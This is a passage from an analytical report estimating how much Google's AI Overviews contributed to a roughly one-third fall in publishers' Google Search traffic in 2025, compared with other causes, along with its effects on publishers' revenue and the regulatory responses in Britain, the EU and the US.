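The loss could also be larger on phones. Agarwal and Sen tested only computers, where an overview can display up to three sources beside the text. Chapekis and colleagues note that on a phone, an overview may display no sources until the user taps "Show more".

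The effect on each search may also have grown during the year. Ahrefs estimated that overviews cut clicks on the top result by 34.5% in March 2025, and its *New Research* put the cut at 58% that December. If the 40% effect grew in the same proportion, it started at about 24%. With a starting rate of 20%, the year's fall would then be 12% instead of 9%.

AI Mode could have added only a little to the fall by December 2025. It made up 0.06% of desktop activity in the United States that month, while traditional search made up about 10%, according to PPC Land (2026), which summarised a report by Datos and SparkToro. Even if every AI Mode visit had replaced an ordinary search and sent nobody to a website, publishers would have lost about 0.6% of their search clicks. The true loss could be larger, because one AI Mode conversation can replace several searches and the data leaves out phones, but it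 would have to be many times larger to explain much of the 34% fall.

### Why it could be smaller

Chartbeat's network is mostly news and media. If overviews appeared on 13.7% of searches, the rate Xu and colleagues found for trending searches, a site would lose about 5% of its clicks to them, including any loss before December 2024. The rate was even lower in politically sensitive categories.

Many other readers search for a publisher by name. Google showed an overview on 15% of navigational searches in the experiment, according to Search Engine Journal, and the researchers could not detect an effect on clicks. If half of a publisher's search traffic came from informational searches and overviews had no effect on the rest, the 12% fall in the table would shrink to 6%.

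Data on desktop searches also suggests a modest effect. PPC Land quotes Rand Fishkin, who runs SparkToro, as seeing "relative stability" in the share of search clicks that went to outside websites through unpaid links. A 9% fall would lower clicks from, say, 44 per 100 searches to 40, so it should have been visible over the year. Overviews may have spread more slowly than the table assumes, or something else may have raised clicks at the same time.

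Semrush found that searches for the same terms led to slightly more clicks after an overview appeared. This is weak evidence against the experiment's result, because people's reasons for searching for a term can change over time.

### The high starting point and fewer searches

Chartbeat's publishers got about 18% more traffic from Google Search in November 2024 than in May 2023. If the whole increase was temporary, losing it would account for a fall of 15% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.18). For US sites, the same calculation gives 21%. These are upper limits, because some of the growth might have lasted without AI Overviews.

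People also searched less. The Datos report found that Google searches per desktop user fell nearly 20% in a year in the United States, but only 2% to 3% in the European Union and Britain. Anicca's *The State of Search in 2025* reports a 15% fall, from 120.7 searches per user in October 2024 to 103 in October 2025, and describes the change as "normalising". October 2024 was the last full month before the US election, so some of this decline probably overlaps with the fall from a high starting point.

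Searches fell more in the United States than in Europe, which helps explain the difference between the regions. In the United States, the table's 9% fall in clicks per search and a 15% to 20% fall in searches together give a loss of 23% to 27%. In Europe, a 16% fall in clicks per search and a fall of about 2.5% in searches give a loss of 18%, close to the 17% that Chartbeat measured. That match is partly luck, because Britain had AI Overviews before the year began and France didn't get them during the year.

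Fishkin suspects that AI answers caused the fall in searches by making second and third attempts unnecessary. If so, AI Overviews also caused part of this loss. But in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding overviews didn't clearly change how often people searched. Searches also barely fell in Europe, even as overviews arrived there.

Chatbots don't explain the regional pattern either. ChatGPT reached 34% to 46% of desktop users in the European data and 25% to 37% in the American data, so searches fell less where more people used it. These shares are much higher than Comscore's, so the two companies probably count users differently, but the figures for both regions come from the same source. Google's share of desktop searches did fall, with Amazon, Bing and YouTube among the main gainers, according to PPC Land. ChatGPT's share shrank slightly. Chatbots could still have taken a few per cent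 of Google's searches, in line with the rough estimate of 6% from Comscore's data.

### Ranking changes

The share of Semrush's search terms that triggered an AI Overview fell from 24.6% in July 2025 to 15.7% in November. By the formula, that should have raised clicks by about 4%, but search's share of page views at North American publishers fell from 21% in the third quarter to 16% in the fourth. This makes it more likely that something other than AI Overviews was the main cause, although Semrush's search terms may not resemble the ones that lead to publishers.

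Google released core updates in March, June and December 2025, the last of which ran from 11 to 29 December. *Times and Substack among few UK winners in December Google update* (Tobitt, 2026) studied the December update's effect on 75 news sites, using an index from the search-data company Sistrix that estimates how prominently a site appears in Google's results. PPC Land reports that 52 of the sites lost visibility, 39 of them by at least a tenth. The Guardian's visibility fell about 12% and The Telegraph's 30%. The index leaves out the "Top Stories" boxes that Google shows for news, so a site could lose visibility without losing the same proportion of its visitors.

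In US results, the New York Times lost 21% of its visibility and Reuters 34%, according to Amsive. Both regained some of it in the week after the update.

The December update arrived too late to explain most of the 34% fall. Chartbeat had already measured a 33% fall for the Reuters Institute in the year to November, before the update began. The samples differ, but the figures are similar enough that a large extra loss in December is unlikely. The March and June updates are more likely causes because they had months to reduce traffic. The June update also finished on 17 July, around when Chartbeat says the steep decline began. But Google had expanded AI Overviews and opened AI Mode to all Americans in May, so those changes fit the timing too.

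Google also penalised publishers that exploited their high rankings by hosting unrelated commercial content, such as shopping pages made by outside companies. PPC Land dates these penalties to 2024 and early 2025, so those imposed before December 2024 had already lowered the traffic level from which the fall is measured.

Ranking changes don't easily explain which pages lost traffic. Tobitt reported that search traffic to Define Media Group's 15 top brands fell 40% for evergreen content but rose 2% for breaking news. A lower ranking for a whole site should usually hurt both. This difference is some of the best evidence that AI Overviews contributed to the fall, but even the table's largest figure for informational searches, 21%, is only about half of the evergreen loss.

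Ranking and AI may not be fully separate causes. Aleyda Solís, a search consultant quoted in Digiday's *Media Briefing*, thought the December update favoured pages that Google's AI could easily extract and summarise. If that is right, Google's AI plans could lower a publisher's ranking even on searches that show no overview. Solís's analysis was early, and Google described the update as a regular one.

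### Other changes to the results page

Clarkson-Bennett, who used to run search at The Telegraph, points out in Sitebulb's *Is AI Killing Publisher Search Traffic?* (2026) that featured snippets, knowledge panels and lists of related questions were taking clicks from publishers long before AI Overviews. These features could explain the fall in 2025 only if Google made them more common or more prominent that year.

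Most of the decline in click-through rates seems to have come before March 2025. PPC Land reports that the click-through rate of the top result on ordinary informational searches fell 45%, from 5.6% in March 2024 to 3.1% in March 2025. Law's later comparison for Ahrefs found a similar fall of 49% on terms without overviews, but over the two years ending in December 2025. The two comparisons used different sets of terms, so this timing assumes that both sets behaved alike.

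Seer Interactive's clients had a higher click-through rate on searches without AI Overviews at the end of 2025 than at the beginning. A few large clients can move that figure, so it doesn't rule out a small loss from layout changes.

### Weaker interest in news

AI Overviews can't directly reduce the number of people who type a newspaper's address into their browser. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) used these direct visits to look for a wider decline. It studied 30 newspaper publishers' websites, using traffic estimates from Similarweb and Semrush.

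The researchers first removed weekly and seasonal patterns from total visits. They then used an algorithm that finds dates when the average level shifts, which identified a modest drop in early 2023. The decline before May 2024 was mostly in direct visits, while visits from search held roughly steady, but after May 2024 both fell.

The later drop in search visits fits the launch of AI Overviews, but it also fits Google's August 2024 core update. The continuing fall in direct visits shows that these publishers also had another problem. The timing matches Define's figures but conflicts with Chartbeat's, in which search traffic was still high in November 2024.

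Publishers may have lost some of their direct visits because they blocked AI companies' crawlers. Zhao and Berman estimate that large publishers lost about 7% of their visits within six weeks of blocking them, possibly because chatbots then mentioned those publishers less. But blocking can't explain the first drop, which came before publishers began blocking crawlers in mid-2023.

Clarkson-Bennett argues that people are losing the habit of visiting publishers. Similarweb's estimates for 15 publishers show that direct traffic fell over three years by 33% at popular titles, 23% at premium ones and 20% at public service ones. Readers under 35 left about a third faster than older ones. Some of them may have moved to the publishers' apps, which these figures would not include.

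Searches for publishers' names fell by 25% to 56% over the same period. This matters more for the 34% fall, because someone who stops searching for "Daily Mirror" no longer arrives through Google. If the decline was steady, it was 9% to 24% a year. If name searches brought half of a publisher's search visits, their decline would lower its search traffic by about 5% to 12% a year. The titles are mostly British newspapers, so the rate may differ for other publishers in Chartbeat's network.

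Define's data supports the same explanation. Search traffic to its top brands' homepages fell 19%, and people who reach a homepage through Google have often searched for the publisher by name. Jessie Willms, a search editor at The Guardian, told Sitebulb that readers are tired of the news and that social media and podcasts now compete for their attention. These changes are slow, however, so they can explain part of a yearly decline but not the sudden steepening in mid-2025.

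### A reasoned range

This report estimates that the spread of AI Overviews cut Google Search page views across Chartbeat's network by 5% to 15% between December 2024 and December 2025, most likely by about 10%. The range is a judgement, not a statistical margin of error. The cut would be near 5% if much of the network's search traffic came from breaking news and name searches, or if AI Overviews already appeared on many searches in December 2024. It would be near 15% if more of the traffic came from informational searches and from countries where AI Overviews were new, and if their effect on each search was stronger by the end of the year.

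The effects of independent causes multiply, so four causes that each reduced traffic by 10% would together produce a 34% fall (0.90⁴ ≈ 0.66). A 10% reduction from AI Overviews would therefore account for about a quarter of the fall. Across the full range, they would account for between about an eighth and two fifths. The high starting point could easily have contributed as much to the fall as AI Overviews, and more in the United States. Ranking changes and weaker interest in news probably account for much of the rest, but the evidence is too thin to estimate their effects separately.

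The share would be larger for a recipe site than for a newspaper. The total loss since May 2024 is larger than the loss in this year. At the trigger rates of early 2026, overviews reduce clicks to websites by about 16% across all searches and 21% on informational ones, compared with having no overviews.

France could provide a check, because Google didn't launch AI Overviews there until July 2026. If Chartbeat has enough French clients, the change in their Google Search traffic between the two Decembers would show how much publishers lost without overviews in their home market. Comparing them with similar publishers in Germany or Spain would give an estimate of the overviews' effect.

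Search Console records from Chartbeat's clients would help separate the other causes. A fall in how often Google showed their links would suggest lower rankings or less search interest, while a fall in click-through rate at the same ranking would suggest overviews or another change to the results page. Researchers would need to divide the records by search type and device, and match them to data on which searches showed an overview.

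Researchers will learn less from publishers' new option to leave Google's AI features. Agarwal and Sen point out that a publisher that opts out is still unlikely to get the click if Google shows an overview based on other sites.

Google could narrow the range most quickly by publishing the figures for clicks to publishers from its internal experiment on how often people search. The experiment ran until April 2025, partly within the year that Chartbeat measured. Those figures would replace much of this arithmetic with a direct measurement.

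## What the fall has done to readership and revenue

Publishers lost a third of their page views from Google Search in 2025. This loss alone would have lowered total page views in Chartbeat's network by only about 3%, because Google Search had supplied less than a tenth of them.

Page views fell about 6% from 2024 to 2025. Chartbeat calls this normal fluctuation after a year full of elections, but it published no data from earlier years for comparison. It expected the Winter Olympics, the World Cup and the US midterms to draw readers in 2026. The Olympics and the World Cup were over by the end of July, yet monthly page views from January to July averaged slightly less than in 2025.

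### Which sources grew

Axios reported in March 2026 that direct and internal traffic were partly offsetting the loss from search. Direct, internal and dark social traffic have all grown as shares of page views. Direct traffic rose from 13.5% to 15.9% between July 2024 and July 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

But the total was shrinking, probably by about 14% between those two Julys. The table applies the shares to a total that falls from 100 to 86:

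| Source | July 2024 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Internal | 37.9 | 34.7 | −8% |
| Direct | 13.5 | 13.7 | +1% |
| Dark social | 7.1 | 9.7 | +37% |
| Google Search | 9.0 | 4.2 | −53% |
| All others, including Discover | 32.5 | 23.7 | −27% |
| **Total** | **100** | **86** | **−14%** |

On this estimate, only dark social grew much, and its growth offset about half of the loss from Google Search. Direct traffic barely changed, and internal traffic fell. If total traffic fell by only 9%, direct traffic grew by about 7%, but internal traffic still fell slightly.

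Internal traffic supplies 40% of page views, but it depends on people first arriving at the site. When Chartbeat traced internal page views back to the start of each visit, direct visits accounted for 25% of all page views instead of 13%. Those 12 percentage points are part of internal traffic's 40, and the other 28 came from people who had arrived some other way, including through search.

### Loyal readers and new ones

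Chartbeat calls readers loyal if they visited a site on at least eight of the last 16 days. Their page views held steady, at 14.98 billion a month in 2024 and 15.02 billion in 2026, nearly half of the network's total. Page views from returning readers, who visit less often, fell 8%, and those from new readers fell 14%.

A loss of search traffic should have roughly this effect, since someone who finds a lawn guide through Google is less likely to be a regular reader. But Chartbeat hasn't published how many new readers come from each source. Discover and social media also introduce people to sites, so the whole 14% can't be attributed to Google Search.

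Loyal readers' share of page views can rise because other readers are viewing fewer pages, so a rise is not necessarily good news for publishers. PPC Land's *Southeast Asia publishers lose 5 of search traffic as Africa gains* reports that this share rose from 55% to 58% in Northern Europe in the second quarter of 2026. If loyal readers viewed as many pages as before, page views from everyone else would have fallen by about 12%.

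Most new readers don't return soon, so a publisher that loses one loses few visits at first. Chartbeat found that only 8% of first-time visitors who viewed one page came back within a week, compared with 22% of those who viewed two. It concludes that publishers should encourage newcomers to open a second page. That may help, but the gap overstates what a better link could achieve, because people who open a second page are probably more interested to begin with.

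The cost could build up over time, because loyal readers drift away and a site has to replace them. Suppose a site has 100,000 loyal readers. Each month 2% of them stop visiting, and 2,000 newer readers take their place. If the site then gains 14% fewer new readers, and the same proportion of them become loyal, only 1,720 people join each month:

> after one year ≈ 97,000 loyal readers
>
> after three years ≈ 92,800
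>
> eventually = 1,720 ÷ 0.02 = 86,000

The loss would hardly show in the site's first year, so a steady loyal audience in 2026 is weak evidence that publishers can do without search. The eventual loss would be smaller if search visitors rarely become regulars, which is plausible for someone who only wanted to check a fact.

### Two sites that each lose 34%

The fall's effect on a publisher depends mostly on how much of its traffic came from Google Search and how it earns its money. For example, a large site might get 9% of its page views from Google Search and earn 40% of its revenue from ads that pay by the page view, while a small site might get 60% of its page views from Google Search and earn all of its revenue from such ads. This example assumes that neither site replaces the visitors it loses.

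| | Large site | Small site |
|---|---:|---:|
| Page views a month | 30,000,000 | 150,000 |
| From Google Search | 2,700,000 | 90,000 |
| Lost in a 34% fall | 918,000 | 30,600 |
| Fall in all page views | 3.1% | 20.4% |
| Fall in revenue | 1.2% | 20.4% |

The large site's staff could overlook a loss of this size amid the ordinary ups and downs of the news. The loss is more serious for the small site, which would have no profit left if it spends 80% of its original revenue on hosting, writers and other costs it can't easily cut.

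These figures include only the page on which each visitor arrives. Chartbeat found that visitors from social media view 1.4 pages per visit. If visitors from search view as many, total page views fall by 4.3% at the large site and 28.6% at the small one. The small site's loss could be larger, because 34% is the average for a network in which small publishers lost far more of their search traffic than large ones.

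### What publishers have reported about money

There is much less evidence about revenue than about traffic. Neither experiment that hid AI Overviews measured what websites earned from their visitors.

Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least 50.6% of the pages cited in the overviews, so many publishers have advertising revenue to lose. Google's own ads, meanwhile, continued to appear alongside the overviews and sometimes above them. The 50.6% figure doesn't measure how much publishers lost, because it includes neither the number of lost visits nor the price of the ads. It also excludes the uncited pages further down the results.

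People Inc. and Ziff Davis, two large American publishers, reported lower ad revenue for the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Digiday's *As Google traffic ebbs, some publishers see social platforms as real revenue*. Revenue fell for both display ads and *programmatic* ads, which computers sell automatically as a page loads. Both companies have lost a lot of search traffic, which may have contributed to the fall. But ad prices also affect this revenue, and the fall alone isn't enough to separate the effect of prices from that of lost traffic.

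Time magazine is a counterexample to Xu and colleagues' claim that lost traffic "maps directly onto revenue displacement". It still gets about half its traffic from Google, but its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, told Digiday that losing all of that traffic would have only a small impact on revenue. To test this, Time built a dashboard that excludes visitors from Google. Most of its money now comes from sponsorships of its franchises, branded content and ads on social media, and its ad revenue grew 22% in 2025.

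Howard gave no exact figures for the test, and an executive who sells sponsorships has good reason to sound confident. The dashboard probably also doesn't show slower effects. Sponsors pay partly for Time's name, and fewer people might know or care about that name if Time lost half its visitors.

An executive at a large lifestyle publisher told Digiday that the company's Google traffic had fallen about 60% in two years, but that the business kept growing because it had expanded its events, custom content and advertising tools. In a separate survey, Digiday found that ads sold directly to advertisers were publishers' most important source of revenue, followed by branded content, with programmatic ads third and events close behind. Small sites without a sales team have fewer of these options.

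Subscriptions could suffer as well. French publishers compared their results before and after Google launched its AI answers in France in July. Sources told Journal du Net, for its article *Les éditeurs en ligne portent plainte contre Google auprès de la Commission*, that traffic had generally fallen and publishers were gaining fewer subscribers. The publishers have not released the numbers, and their comparison spans the summer holidays. To show how much of the change came from Google, they would need to compare these results with the same months of 2025 or with publishers in another country.

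### What publishers expect

In late 2025 the Reuters Institute surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries. On average they expected search traffic to fall 43% over three years, and about a fifth expected to lose more than 75%, according to Tobitt. The average forecast is equivalent to a fall of about 17% a year, compounded. Chartbeat measured a 40.2% fall in the year to July 2026, so the forecast already looks optimistic for publishers like those in its network.

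The survey records what executives believed just after a very bad year for search, but those beliefs affect what publishers produce. Most executives planned to put less effort into traditional Google search, and they rated service journalism, general news and evergreen content as the least important areas to focus on. If they follow through, publishers will produce fewer of the guides and explainers that bring in search visitors, and search traffic will fall further even if Google changes nothing.

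Digiday described a forecast that one large lifestyle publisher built for itself. The publisher assumes that AI Mode will spread to about 80% of Google searches, by the end of 2027 in the slower of two scenarios. It estimates the effect on each of its titles and predicts that Google traffic will fall by another 30% to 40% over the next few years.

The prediction is reasonable if the 80% is right. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people in AI Mode made about 32% fewer organic clicks per search than people using ordinary Google:

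> fall in clicks if AI Mode handles 80% of searches = 0.80 × 0.32 ≈ 26%

The publisher also allows for readers moving to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which could account for the rest. But the 80% is a guess about Google's plans, and AI Mode made up well under 1% of desktop activity in the United States at the end of 2025. A business publisher interviewed by Digiday projects the trend of the past two years and treats the result as an exercise, because its managers can't agree on when search traffic might disappear.

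### Why opting out may not bring visitors back

Britain has gone furthest in regulating Google's AI answers. On 3 June 2026 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their content in AI features. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also covers clear attribution and data on how people engage with publishers' content. Google has since made its opt-out and click data available worldwide.

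The control currently covers all of Google's AI search features together, so a publisher can't leave AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode. Google must offer controls for individual pages by 3 March 2027, according to Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google’s AI visibility push complicates the opt-out*. The Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, also wants the CMA to make Google offer a separate control for each feature. In November one publisher told Digiday that "everyone is holding off" until the click data arrived.

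Agarwal and Sen's results suggest that opting out would do little for a single publisher. On searches with an overview, people made 0.37 organic clicks per search, and links inside the overview drew about 8% of all clicks:

> clicks on the overview's links ≈ 0.37 × 0.08 ≈ 0.03 per search
>
> clicks lost because of the overview = 0.62 − 0.37 = 0.25 per search

A publisher that opts out gives up its chance at the 0.03 from the overview's links. It recovers part of the 0.25 lost only if Google stops showing the overview, and Google can usually write one from other sites. This is why Radsch, who puts the links' share at about 7%, argues that letting publishers opt out one at a time will not reverse the damage. If most of the good sources on a subject opted out together, Google might have to stop showing overviews on it, but each publisher would have an incentive to stay in and get the remaining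 links.

Publishers have other reasons to stay. Some expect to lose their place in the "Top Stories" box that Google now puts inside overviews if they leave. Others have started charging brands for help getting into AI answers, a business that depends on the publisher's own pages appearing there. In Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally*, one executive in that business said click data had little to do with it.

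The CMA also expects the opt-out to give publishers more bargaining power when they negotiate payment. That could work for a publisher with reporting that Google can't find elsewhere. It seems less likely to work for a recipe site, because Google can do without any single recipe. About 400 publishers have joined a Google pilot that licenses their news for AI, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Agarwal and Sen warn that licensing would favour large publishers, which have more bargaining power, and that payments might replace lost ad revenue but not the chance to win subscribers. Paying for each citation has a similar drawback.

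They also suggest that Google make source links much more prominent. That would address the lost visits more directly, but their experiment didn't test it.

### The cases in Europe and the United States

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers whose content it uses for AI (SCL, *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes*, 2025). In July 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's opt-out and what would influence their decision. Their answers could affect the outcome, according to Foo (*EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Googles AI search opt-out*). Five French industry groups added a complaint on 29 October, while the investigation was still under way. Google could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to Rijo (*Google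 faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026).

American publishers have had less success. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier found that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to order an opt-out. He accepted that publishers faced new challenges but wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it", as Radsch recounts. Mehta has since dismissed antitrust claims against Google by Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, and the education company Chegg, according to Abu-Fadel.

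Publishers now have experimental evidence that AI Overviews reduce clicks, which Mehta did not have in 2025. Agarwal and Sen say this evidence doesn't establish an antitrust violation, because they did not study how to define the market or whether Google unlawfully excluded competitors. A publisher seeking damages would also have to show what the missing visits were worth.
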